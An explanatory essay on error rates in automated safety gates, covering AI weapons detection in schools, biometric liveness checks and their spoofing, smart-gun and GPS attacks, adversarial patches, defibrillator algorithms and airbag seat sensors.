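Speed may have been part of the problem. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports a claim that it takes less than five seconds to go from capturing the image to alerting the police. That leaves little time to study an ambiguous picture or check the footage before and after it. A slower check might catch more mistakes but would delay the response to a real attack.

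ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". That total doesn't show how many of the guns were real. Jacobs writes that the company has published little data on its accuracy or false alarms, and that the Florida district would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

### A gun outside the picture

Making camera software more sensitive doesn't help when the gun is out of view. After the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School, Omnilert told Undark that the attacker had not brandished his gun in view of the cameras running its software. The company now recommends that schools turn on gun detection for every eligible camera. This could help if another camera has a view of the gun, but it would also give the software more harmless images to mistake for guns.

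Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the Antioch High School shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer of its system in May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, he alleges that Omnilert later removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts. Days after the shooting, the district installed Evolv scanners at the school.

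A scanner might have found the gun at the door, a big advantage over an alarm that depends on the attacker showing it. Even if a camera had detected the gun in the cafeteria and raised an alert in only five seconds, much of the shooting could have been over before anyone reacted. At Kenwood the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. Camera software is more useful if an attacker approaches the building with a gun in his hand, because staff may then have time to lock the doors.

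This affects how seriously to take Omnilert's claim that a missed gun is the worst possible outcome. In the rule for choosing a threshold, the weight given to a missed gun is the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the alert would have come too late to change anything, that weight is close to zero, however terrible the shooting is. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, as telling Ars Technica that he had never seen one where there was "a lack of notification".

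### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners. Off the Kuff's *Evolv sued over false advertising claims for its AI-aided weapons detection system*, a blog post that reproduces a news report, says the claims covered both detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items. The FTC highlighted a case in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife in his backpack through an Evolv scanner and later stabbed a classmate. Utica replaced the high school's scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

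Under a settlement with the FTC, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about its products and had to let schools cancel their contracts. A Baltimore councilman said the FTC had determined that the scanners couldn't identify different weapons, but settling a case doesn't establish how well a product works.

Little independent evidence exists to settle the question. A lawsuit by the Utica victim, reported by Louisville Public Media, alleges that Evolv paid for a report that gave high marks for detecting knives and presented it as "fully independent." A paid test can still be accurate, but buyers need to know who chose the weapons, the scanner's settings and which results to publish.

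Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that camera software for detecting guns works well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well it works in the real world. Undark also reports that there is little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting.

Lawmakers may require these systems before that evidence exists. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that at least three states were considering bills to require weapon detectors at the entrances of all public schools. Georgia's bill would let schools meet the requirement with traditional metal detectors instead of AI systems.

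### Why a few real weapons can't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of weapons a detector finds divided by the number people carry within its range. Schools know how many weapons the detector finds, but they usually learn about a missed one only if someone uses it or staff find it later.

Baltimore City's scanners found no guns in a year, perhaps because nobody carried one through or because the scanners missed them. The scanners may also have deterred students from bringing guns, which would be a large benefit even without any true alarms. Deterrence is the best argument for a detector that finds nothing, but metal detectors might deter students just as well, and a count of alerts can't measure the deterrent effect of either.

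Schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, found three guns in one school year. The Evolv scanner found one, and a district spokesman told Louisville Public Media that staff had discovered the other two before anyone tried to bring them into the buildings. The scanner therefore found the only gun known to have reached it, so the count does not show a detection rate of one in three. We can learn almost nothing about the detection rate from a single gun.

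Evolv's larger numbers also don't include the weapons it missed. Its executives said that it had screened 350 million people in 2022 and detected 176,000 weapons, or about one for every 2,000 people. Its detection rate would be 100% if it missed no weapons, but 50% if it missed as many as it detected.

A vendor can also make the rate look better by narrowing the definition of a miss. Omnilert's chief executive said Antioch was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", because the gun wasn't visible. Excluding such cases is fair when judging how well the software recognises guns in an image. But a school wants to know how often the system will detect an attacker, so it has to count guns that never appear on camera.

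Testing scanners with known weapons avoids the problem of not knowing how many weapons pass through them. According to a Vice News investigation described in Education Week (2023), officials from another district warned Charlotte-Mecklenburg that they had got a Glock handgun past the scanners. One such miss proves that a scanner can miss a gun, but not how often. Ten detections in a row would not prove much either, since a scanner that misses a quarter of all guns would still detect ten in a row about 6% of the time. Schools would need many more trials, with different weapons, bags and positions on the body, at their usual sensitivity setting.

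### Can people filter out the false alarms?

Omnilert argues that many false alerts are acceptable because a person can reject one in seconds, while a missed gun may lead to deaths. That argument depends on how well the person can check the alert.

The argument is strongest for entrance scanners, where the person who checks the alarm can open the bag. The search usually settles whether there is a weapon, and a student stopped by a false alarm loses some time and privacy. A reviewer looking at camera footage often has only the same ambiguous image that the software misclassified.

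Reviewers have to be extremely reliable when their mistakes can send armed police to a child. At Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day, Baltimore County would have about 4,400 a year. If reviewers wrongly passed on only one in 1,000, police would still confront a harmless person about four times a year. Cutting the number of false alerts would therefore make students safer even if the reviewers were very good.

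If the alert at Kenwood had gone only to the reviewers until they confirmed it, the principal would have had no reason to call the police. But this would also have delayed the warning to everyone else by up to two minutes, which could matter in a real shooting. A school could reduce that risk by locking the outside doors as soon as an alert comes in, while the reviewers check the image, and calling armed police only once they confirm it.

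## How can false inputs win permission?

The student in Florida whose clarinet triggered a lockdown fooled the camera by accident. An attacker trying to fool a gate needs to find only one kind of input that it gets wrong, however low its average error rate is.

### The average and the weak point

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 algorithms for telling real faces from fake ones. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the results for each type of fake. The table shows how one algorithm, from the company ID R&D, performed against people trying to pass as someone else. Its threshold was set to refuse 1% of real faces.

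| Type of fake | Share the algorithm missed |
|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges and the hands holding it | 0.5% |
| Silicone mask | 2% |
| First undisclosed type | 10% |
| Second undisclosed type | 42% |
| Third undisclosed type | 42% |

The average of the six rates is about 16%. An attacker who knew the algorithm's weaknesses would choose one of the last two types and succeed 42% of the time. NIST described only the fakes that several developers could detect well, so it didn't reveal which ones work best.

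### Copied fingers and faces

A fingerprint or face lock has to establish that the finger or face matches the owner's and that it is real. Engineers call the second step a liveness check, and they call showing a fake to the sensor a presentation attack. An international standard defines two error rates for this check:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the check accepts as real.
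- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real fingers or faces that it rejects as fake.

On a gate, the first kind of error can cause a false permission and the second a false refusal. In NIST's tests, each algorithm gave an image a score s between −1 (certainly real) and +1 (certainly fake). For a threshold T,

APCER = (number of fakes with s < T) / (number of fakes)

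BPCER = (number of real faces with s ≥ T) / (number of real faces)

Lowering T makes the check stricter, which stops more fakes but also refuses more real people. The effect can be large. These are the results of an algorithm from CyberLink, a Taiwanese company, against the second undisclosed type of fake:

| Setting | Fakes accepted | Real people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13% | 1% |
| Strict | 1% | 20.7% |

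For every 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real faces, the strict setting stops 120 more fakes and rejects 197 more real people. If one attempt in 1,000 is a fake, it rejects about 1,640 more real people for each extra fake it stops. A bank might accept this because a customer can try again or phone, but a gun that failed to recognise its owner one time in five would be too unreliable for self-defence.

The risk at the lenient setting is also higher than 13%, because an attacker can try more than once. If five different fakes each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about half the time, compared with about 5% of the time at the strict setting. Like an owner's retries, these attempts may not be independent, so the real figure could be lower. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce the risk but could lock out the owner.

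Testing a lock only with other people's real fingers can make it look much more secure than it is. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, describe a contest in which complete fingerprint systems had to recognise the owner and reject both strangers and fakes. These are the results for the three systems that use a contact sensor:

| System | Accepted a stranger's real finger | Accepted a fake of the owner's finger | Refused the owner's real finger |
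|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | 0.11% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 0.28% | 50.7% | 18.8% |
| UNIFESP | 0.14% | 0.22% | 99.7% |

A stranger using their own finger would get past JIIOV's system about once in 900 attempts, but someone with a fake of the owner's finger would get past it about once in six. The first figure is useful to a parent worried about a child picking up a gun, but it is of almost no use for judging the risk from a thief who has prepared a fake. UNIFESP's system accepted very few fakes, but it also accepted hardly any real owners, which the organisers attribute to a mismatch between its liveness check and its matching software.

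The way attackers make a fake fingerprint also affects how often it passes. JIIOV's liveness check missed about 7% of fakes made with the owner's cooperation, but 46% to 49% of those made by a newer method that starts from a print the owner left behind. Thieves are unlikely to have the owner's cooperation, so the second result is more relevant to smart guns.

### What a coded reply proves

Fingerprint and face locks rely on recognition, whereas encrypted IFF relies on authentication, which checks whether the other side holds a secret. In a simple version, the two sides share a secret key K. One sends a random challenge c, and the other calculates a reply from the key and the challenge:

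r = F(K, c)

The first side does the same calculation and compares the results. If F is secure, someone without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 32-bit reply would be right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Replaying an old reply doesn't work either, because the next challenge will be different. If someone steals the key, its owner can replace it, which isn't possible with a copied fingerprint.

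A correct reply proves only that it came from a device with the key. The enemy may have captured the transponder, or a friendly pilot may be about to attack the wrong target. If the press reports about the F-15Es lost over Kuwait are right, a correct reply from the Kuwaiti F/A-18 would have accurately identified it as friendly, without any warning that its pilot was about to attack them.

An attacker can also get the right reply without stealing the key. In a relay attack, equipment near the gate passes the gate's challenge to a second device near the real token and sends the token's reply back. A smart gun could unlock this way even though its owner's ring was in another room. The iGun shotgun requires two codes, but this wouldn't necessarily help, since the real ring would supply both.

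The lock can detect a relay by timing the token's reply. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if the token is 10 metres away, the round trip takes at least 67 nanoseconds longer than if it were next to the gun. The lock therefore needs a very precise clock, and the token has to reply after a short, predictable delay.

### The Armatix demonstration

In 2017 a hacker who calls himself Plore showed that an attacker may not need the code. WRAL TechWire's *Hacker cracks smart gun security to shoot it without approval* (2017) reports that he defeated the Armatix iP1, a pistol that unlocks when its owner's watch is nearby, in three ways. In one, he interfered with the gun directly and fired it with no watch nearby. In another, he jammed the radio link so that the gun wouldn't fire. IBTimes UK's *Armatix smart gun hack* reports that his equipment was cheap.

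The iP1 had passed California's firing test four years earlier, but nobody in that test was trying to defeat the lock. A secure code also does little good if someone can release the mechanism it controls another way.

Plore's demonstration concerned one model of smart gun, and he acknowledged that future ones might authorise users differently. It doesn't show how often thieves would succeed with the same attack. But once someone has found a working method, others can copy it, so later attacks can be easier than the first.

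### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the timing of weak radio signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that produce a false position. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them.

A drone's location lock could permit a flight it should block if a false position places the drone outside a forbidden zone, or ground a drone that is allowed to fly if a false position places it inside one. On airliners, a false position can affect the system that warns pilots about high ground. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, lists both false "pull up" warnings and missing warnings among the possible effects.

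Spoofing is often harder for pilots to notice than jamming. When jamming blocks GPS, the instruments usually show the loss, but Aviation Week's *Spoofing* explains that pilots may see nothing different when the position is false. Several systems use the same GPS signal, including navigation, terrain warnings and the aircraft's broadcasts of its own position, so they may agree with one another even when they are all wrong.

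GPS interference has become common. In IATA's data, aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025 (provisional). These figures come from aircraft data, so they don't depend on pilots reporting problems. But they count only lost signals, and a spoofer may give an aircraft a false position without any signal loss. IATA was still developing a way to count spoofing in the same data.

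The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The article also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports more than 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing combined for 2024. These totals don't measure how often a false position led a crew or an automatic system to do something dangerous.

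Reports to national regulators have also increased. The Swiss aviation regulator received about 4,000 reports of interference in 2024, up from 230 in 2020, according to FOCA's *GPS malfunction*. India counted 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. Part of the increase in reports may come from pilots reporting more often. IATA's aircraft data avoid that problem and show that the rate of lost signals doubled in four years.

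Most airliners that receive false signals are probably not the intended targets. A passing airliner may receive a signal meant for a drone. IATA says that military forces are the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and about 80% of the cases reported to the Swiss regulator occurred in south-eastern Europe and the Middle East. *Observations of Spoofing* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes effects on flights near conflict regions such as Syria.

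### Patterns that hide a person

An attacker can also make an image classifier fail by changing what it sees. For a digital image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that moves the classifier's score past its threshold τ:

f(x + δ) ≥ τ, where no pixel changes by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. In a physical attack, the attacker instead prints a conspicuous pattern, called an adversarial patch, and puts it on a person or object. This is much harder than changing pixels directly, because the pattern has to work when a camera captures it from different distances and angles and in different light.

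Many patches aim to stop a detector from finding a person. If a gate blocks an action whenever someone is in the way, as a car's braking system might, missing that person would cause a false permission. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a patch printed on A4 paper and attached to a pedestrian's chest, filmed at distances from 20 metres down to zero. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but completely failed to find them with the patch. The researchers say they couldn't strictly control conditions outdoors, so lighting or movement may account for some of the difference.

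In other experiments, the effect depended heavily on distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a summary of how accurately it finds objects, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from next to the patch to nine metres away. Brighter light also weakened the attack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, in which the patch was most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.

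A patch that works only at such short distances would be more dangerous near a robot or a doorway than in front of a fast car. At 50 km/h, a car covers nine metres in about 0.65 seconds, so it needs to detect a pedestrian from much further away to stop in time. If the patch is weak at that longer distance, the car may already be braking by the time the patch starts to work.

Even without a patch, people are harder to detect at a distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found this with cardboard-style cut-outs of people. A fair experiment therefore needs to film the same scene with no patch or a random one. The paper's patches also became less effective with distance, and the researchers called physical attacks "erratic". They expected a patch to work best when it faced the camera and to weaken as the angle increased.

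A patch designed for one detector may not fool another. *AngleRoCL* (2025) tested patches against several detectors, but it tested older kinds of patch on the same detectors used to design them. Real attackers may not have this advantage, since manufacturers often keep their software secret.

The organisers of the LivDet fingerprint contest tested an attacker without this advantage. They trained their own detector, altered images of fake fingerprints until it accepted them, and then gave the images to the contestants' systems. For one material, the alteration raised the share of fakes that JIIOV's system accepted from 31% to 78%, but lowered the share that UNIFESP's system accepted from 27% to 1%.

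The organisers altered digital images, so a real attacker would have to insert the images behind the sensor or reproduce the changes in a physical fake. But the organisers called their attacks "relatively naive" and thought more sophisticated ones could do much more damage.

### When the attacker wants a refusal

Someone who can't make a gate permit an action may still benefit from making it refuse. A burglar could jam a homeowner's smart gun to stop it from firing, as Plore showed was possible with the iP1. Covering or dazzling the camera could also disable a gun that relies on face recognition. This kind of attack is often easier than forging an input, because drowning out a signal takes less knowledge than imitating it.

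The effect of jamming depends on how the gate responds to a missing or jammed signal. The iP1 stays locked without a signal from the watch, so jamming causes a false refusal. A gun built to the 2016 police specification unlocks when it detects jamming, so the same attack could cause a false permission. Jamming the IFF replies of friendly aircraft could likewise lead air defence crews to shoot the aircraft down.

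Altered inputs can cause refusals too. In the LivDet contest, the alterations stopped Dermalog's system from extracting a usable fingerprint from up to 88% of the fakes of one material. The system correctly rejects such fakes, but if an attacker could cause the same failure with the owner's real finger, perhaps by dirtying the sensor, the owner would be locked out.

### Defences and the attackers they have faced

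Some liveness checks are now very good at rejecting the fakes used in tests. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Six were "active" systems, which require an action such as blinking or turning the head, and 12 were "passive" systems, which analyze only the image. Eight of the passive systems met the limit on refusing real users, but only one, made by Paravision, met the limit on accepting fakes. It accepted 1.7% of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5% of real users.

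One active system accepted no fakes but refused 6% of real users, exceeding the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every limit but took an average of 23 seconds. That delay may be fine for opening a bank account, but a gun has to unlock in a fraction of a second.

A company can truthfully advertise a perfect result against one kind of attack even if its system failed the test as a whole. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the overall limit, so Aware's must have missed too many fakes in the other classes.

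In an earlier test by the department, two active and two passive systems stopped every fake. However, Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system had an error rate of 88% against printouts and screens, though the median was 2%. Active systems also had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people, perhaps because some found the instructions hard to follow. Results also depended on the phone. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's system, which stopped every fake, met the 3% limit on refusing real users on both Android phones in the test.

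Changing the camera can cause a much bigger problem. Dermalog's phone-camera entry in the LivDet contest rejected about 1% or fewer of real fingers on two iPhones and a Samsung, but 93% on a Huawei phone. Its training data came partly from other sensors in the test, but not from the Huawei. A gun maker that replaced a camera with a newer model would therefore need to repeat the tests, even if the software stayed the same.

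NIST found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm against every type of impersonation it tested. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single image. But NIST used recorded images of attacks that were already public. It didn't test attackers who feed a false image directly into the software, or who study one product and keep changing their fakes until one works.

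Defences against patches can also cause errors. In physical tests reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, two defences removed the effect of a printed patch. A third had done well on digital images, but with real cameras it tended to mistake people for patches, which made the detector fail. A gate that relied on that defence to detect pedestrians could miss someone who wasn't wearing a patch.

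IATA recommends that crews guard against false satellite positions by comparing GPS with other evidence, such as ground-based radio beacons, air traffic control, or an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement without outside signals. The Swiss regulator describes a crew that switched off GPS after interference and continued safely with other radio navigation until the signal returned ten minutes later. The regulator thinks that losing GPS has little effect on safety because aircraft have these alternatives, but that spoofing may be more serious. A receiver that also uses Galileo or another satellite system may help, though IATA warns that interference across the whole frequency range could affect all these systems.

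Cross-checks protect against spoofing only if a person or an automatic system notices the disagreement in time. Receivers can also be slow to recover from interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that they often took more than 30 minutes.

So far, these defences have mostly faced interference that wasn't aimed at airliners. In July 2026 EASA revised its safety bulletin to warn that jamming and spoofing were becoming more severe and more sophisticated. Aviation Week quotes a warning that airlines must prepare for attackers who try to take an aircraft off course. Such an attacker could move the false position gradually to avoid an obvious jump. Crews have coped with stray military signals, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a gradual shift.

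## How are error rates measured in defibrillators and airbags?

A defibrillator's errors on past patients are a better guide to its future errors than a fingerprint lock's are, because nobody disguises a heart rhythm to fool a defibrillator the way a thief might fake a fingerprint. Defibrillators and the sensors that control passenger airbags also have public performance requirements, which give testers definite targets to check.

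### A goal for each rhythm

Philips (2017) describes a defibrillator algorithm that examines four features of each 4.5-second segment of the ECG. The features include the heart rate, the regularity of the rhythm and the shape of the QRS complex, the spike that appears when the ventricles contract.

Engineers report the accuracy of defibrillator algorithms as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which the device advises a shock, so a sensitivity of 90% means a false refusal rate of 10%. Specificity is the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it advises no shock, so a specificity of 99% means a false permission rate of 1%.

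In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) published goals for both. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) says that national and international standards use them too. The table shows the goals next to results from real rescues with Cardiac Science's Powerheart and related defibrillators. The results come from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018).

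| Rhythm | Minimum sample | Goal | Lower confidence limit | Result in real rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 200 | Shock advised in over 90% | Over 87% | Over 93% of 1,035 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Shock advised in over 75% | Over 67% | Over 97% of 58 |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | No shock advised in over 99% | Over 97% | 100% of 428 |
| Asystole (a flat line) | 100 | No shock advised in over 95% | Over 92% | Over 99% of 1,969 |
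| Other non-shockable rhythms | 30 | No shock advised in over 95% | Over 88% | Over 96% of 965 |

The minimum sample size stops a manufacturer from claiming success on a handful of recordings. The lower confidence limit is the worst performance still compatible with the results at 90% confidence, and it must meet a separate threshold.

Separate goals for different rhythms prevent common rhythms from hiding errors on rarer ones. Flat lines made up 1,969 of the 3,362 non-shockable rhythms in the Cardiac Science records. A device that wrongly advised a shock for a tenth of the normal rhythms, and made no other errors, would have an overall specificity of 98.7% on these records, even though its error rate for normal rhythm would be ten times the limit.

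The goals set no pass mark for "fine" fibrillation, whose waves are so small that it can look like a flat line. Manufacturers only have to report the result. The Cardiac Science algorithm advised a shock for 56% of 229 such recordings, so a device can meet every goal and still withhold a shock from nearly half of the patients in this group.

The same algorithm had earlier detected all 92 shockable episodes in a clinical trial with 117 patients. It detected a smaller share of coarse fibrillation episodes in real rescues. The patients may have been different, but the figure from real rescues is more useful for deciding whether to put the device in an airport.

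### Why a wrong shock counts for more

The goals allow a device to miss up to 10% of coarse fibrillation but to advise a shock for no more than 1% of normal rhythms. Krauthamer and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, explain that the limits reflect the risks and benefits of shocking each rhythm. A shock can disrupt a normal heartbeat. People also collapse for reasons other than cardiac arrest, and *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* stresses that a defibrillator must not mistake a fast but stable heartbeat for fibrillation. The limit for flat lines is looser, which makes sense because there is no heartbeat to disrupt, though a useless shock still interrupts chest compressions.

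A missed shock is often only delayed, because a conventional defibrillator analyses the rhythm again after two minutes. Research cited in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* found that each minute of delay reduces the chance of survival by 10–12% without compressions and by 3–4% with them. The second analysis may also fail if the algorithm handles the patient's rhythm badly.

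The low base rate of shockable rhythms is another reason to require high specificity. Krauthamer and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 23% of adults and 14% of children with apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. At those rates, if a defibrillator had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, 96.4% of the shocks it advised for adults and 93.6% of those for children would be correct. If its specificity were also 90%, those figures would fall to about 73% and 59%.

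### Analysing the heart during compressions

The AHA goals apply to ECG recordings without interference, such as noise from chest compressions. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) reports how well an algorithm analysed heart rhythms during compressions in real cardiac arrests. The data came from DEFI 2022, a study of patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade between January 2021 and January 2022.

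The algorithm is designed for patients whose hearts start fibrillating again after a shock, which often happens within a minute. It works in two steps:

1. While the rescuer continues compressions, it analyses 16 seconds of ECG. It can act on the result once at least a minute of compressions has passed.
2. If it detects a shockable rhythm, it asks the rescuer to stop and analyses another five seconds of clean ECG. It advises a shock only if the second analysis agrees.

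If the first step keeps finding no shockable rhythm, compressions continue for the usual two minutes before a standard check.

The study included 285 consecutive patients over 12 whose first analysis had called for a shock. Three emergency physicians labelled the recordings and discussed any disagreements. Across 3,144 decisions, including the standard checks, sensitivity for fibrillation was 94.9%, with a lower confidence limit of 93.7%. Specificity was at least 99.3% for every type of non-shockable rhythm.

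The first step did much worse on flat lines. It wrongly detected a shockable rhythm in 72 of 535 cases, a specificity of 86.5% against a goal of 95%. Compressions add waves to a signal that should have almost none. The second step rejected all 72, so none of these errors led to a shock, but the rescuers had stopped compressions unnecessarily. Counting other rhythms as well, 28% of the patients who had an analysis during compressions had at least one unnecessary pause, typically of about ten seconds.

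Requiring two analyses to agree reduces false permissions but adds false refusals. The first step recognised 92.9% of fibrillation cases and the second confirmed 98.4% of those, so only 91.4% passed both. Patients still benefited on average, because the median time from renewed fibrillation to the next shock fell from 117 seconds to 53.

A very short pause in compressions may solve the problem with flat lines. The algorithms in *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* correctly classified 86–91% of flat lines when compressions were uninterrupted. All of them exceeded 95% when the recording included two to three seconds without compressions.

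The DEFI results are less informative about other rhythms. The study recorded only three cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia and 16 analyses of normal rhythm, when the minimum samples were 50 and 100 respectively. Two of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Schiller Médical, and one of them held the algorithm's patents, so an independent study would be useful, although another team could check the labels using the stored recordings.

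Didon and colleagues also compare their results with those of Stryker's cprINSIGHT, which can return "pause needed" instead of deciding during compressions, and did so in about 30% of analyses. It detected 81.8% of fibrillation without a pause, and 95.4% after pausing to check the uncertain cases. The first figure is more relevant to how often compressions can continue, and the second to how often the patient eventually gets a shock.

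Defibtech's algorithm is designed for clean signals, and in the 2026 test described earlier, compression noise cut its sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation to about 72%. The researchers took 40 recordings of compressions on patients with flat lines and mixed them with clean ECGs from other people, making the noise about twice as powerful as the heart's signal. They therefore knew the true rhythm in each case, but noise varies in a real arrest, and the device's users would normally stop compressions for the analysis. The 72% figure applies to one level of noise and doesn't measure how often the device misses fibrillation in practice.

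The researchers then used machine learning to remove the noise, which raised sensitivity to 97.5%. This figure leaves out the 6.7% of fibrillation recordings that the system marked as indeterminate. If the patients in those recordings also went without an immediate shock, sensitivity would be about 91%.

### Children and rare rhythms

Children's hearts normally beat faster than adults', so an algorithm designed for adults could mistake a harmless fast rhythm for a dangerous one. In *Sensitivity and specificity of an automated external defibrillator algorithm*, Atkins, Scott and colleagues (2008) tested an algorithm designed for children on recordings from 198 children. The algorithm recognised 115 of 120 shockable rhythms and 583 of 585 non-shockable ones, including 99% of fast rhythms that start above the ventricles.

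Those recordings were all at least nine seconds long and clear enough for specialists to classify. The paediatric field study *Automated external defibrillator* instead used recordings from real emergencies that the Paris Fire Brigade attended between 2010 and 2018. Sensitivity was lower, at 89.4%. The algorithm did not make the feared error of deciding to shock a child's normal rhythm in any of 114 recordings. It made three wrong decisions to shock on other rhythms because unusually large T-waves, a later part of the heartbeat, led it to count some beats twice.

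The device recognised only two of the six cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia, compared with 94% of 78 in the test by Atkins and colleagues. The two studies used different algorithms, so field conditions may not have caused the extra misses. The six cases were also far below the minimum of 50, and the 73 recordings of fibrillation were below the minimum of 200. The Paris researchers used the adult goals because nobody had set any for children.

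Some of the reasons the researchers gave for the missed shocks could help improve the algorithm. In some recordings, the heart rate was just below the cut-off of 150 beats a minute for shockable tachycardia. In others, fibrillation was so fast that it resembled electrical noise from muscles. The researchers also thought that some recordings the experts had labelled "shockable" showed a fast rhythm from above the ventricles, so those labels may have been wrong.

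Waiting for more rescues would fill such gaps slowly. Cardiac Science's records, covering 17 years and devices around the world, contained only 58 cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia. For rare rhythms, manufacturers need to collect recordings from many hospitals and emergency services and test the algorithm on all of them. Pooling children's recordings with adults' would produce a large enough sample sooner but could hide a problem that affects only children.

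### When the rescuer makes the error

A patient can go without a needed shock even if the algorithm classifies the heart rhythm correctly. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) examined 3,448 rhythms recorded during cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Patients with shockable rhythms received appropriate treatment 81.0% of the time. Of the 130 missed shocks, the researchers attributed 70 to the operator and 55 to the device, and couldn't classify the other five. The system delivered two inappropriate shocks.

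These figures imply about 684 shockable rhythms. Counting only the device's 55 errors raises sensitivity to about 92%. That figure is right for an engineer deciding whether to change the algorithm, but a city estimating how many lives its defibrillators will save should use the 81%, because a patient needs both the device and the rescuer to perform correctly.

Complaints about the Powerheart show how people and devices can fail together. The FDA summary covers 19 deaths reported to the company between January 2014 and August 2016:

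- In 11 cases, the device kept telling rescuers to open the pads after they had placed them on the patient. The company found that they hadn't peeled the pads off their liner properly, so the electrical contact was poor.
- In five, rescuers pressed the shock button before it started flashing, so it did nothing.
- In three, the voice prompts were silent because rough handling had damaged the speaker.

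The manufacturer attributed the first 16 to users, but its design choices also mattered. A prompt warning that the liner was still on the pads might have saved some of those 11 patients. A fully automatic model doesn't need anyone to press a button at the right moment.

Laboratory tests may not reveal these problems. In Cardiac Science's usability studies, 98–100% of participants delivered a shock, but only 15 people used one model and 62 used another, all in simulations.

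### Who is in the passenger seat?

A passenger airbag can protect an adult in a crash but injure a child, so the car's sensors must detect which of them is in the seat before a crash. In the Honda system described in AARP's *Honda, Acura Recall Over 750,000 Cars for Faulty Airbags*, a sensor measures the weight on the seat and switches the airbag off at about 65 pounds (29 kg) or less. Inflating the airbag in front of a child is a false permission, and leaving it off for an adult who needs it is a false refusal.

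The weight on a seat is only indirect evidence of who is sitting there, because a heavy child seat adds to the load and an adult who leans on the door or pushes against the floor reduces it.

The US rule for airbags, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, lets manufacturers protect children by switching the airbag off. Testers put dummies the size of a one-, three- and six-year-old in the seat, in various positions and child seats, and the airbag must be off. They then use a dummy the size of a small woman, and it must be on. Because the testers know which dummy is in the seat, they can check for both errors, leaving the airbag on for a child and switching it off for an adult. A ten-year-old's size falls between the largest child dummy and the woman, so passing doesn't show whether the airbag will be on or off for a child that age. The test also can't show whether a sensor will still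 work after years of heat, damp and use.

### Sensors that fail after the test

In February 2024 Honda recalled about 750,000 vehicles in the United States because the seat sensor could fail to switch the airbag off. OPB's *Honda recalls 750,000 vehicles over air bag flaw* (2024) reports that humidity could crack a capacitor, a small electrical component, and cause a short circuit. A supplier had changed the circuit board's material after a natural disaster. The people at risk were infants in car seats, children and anyone shorter than 4 feet 11 inches.

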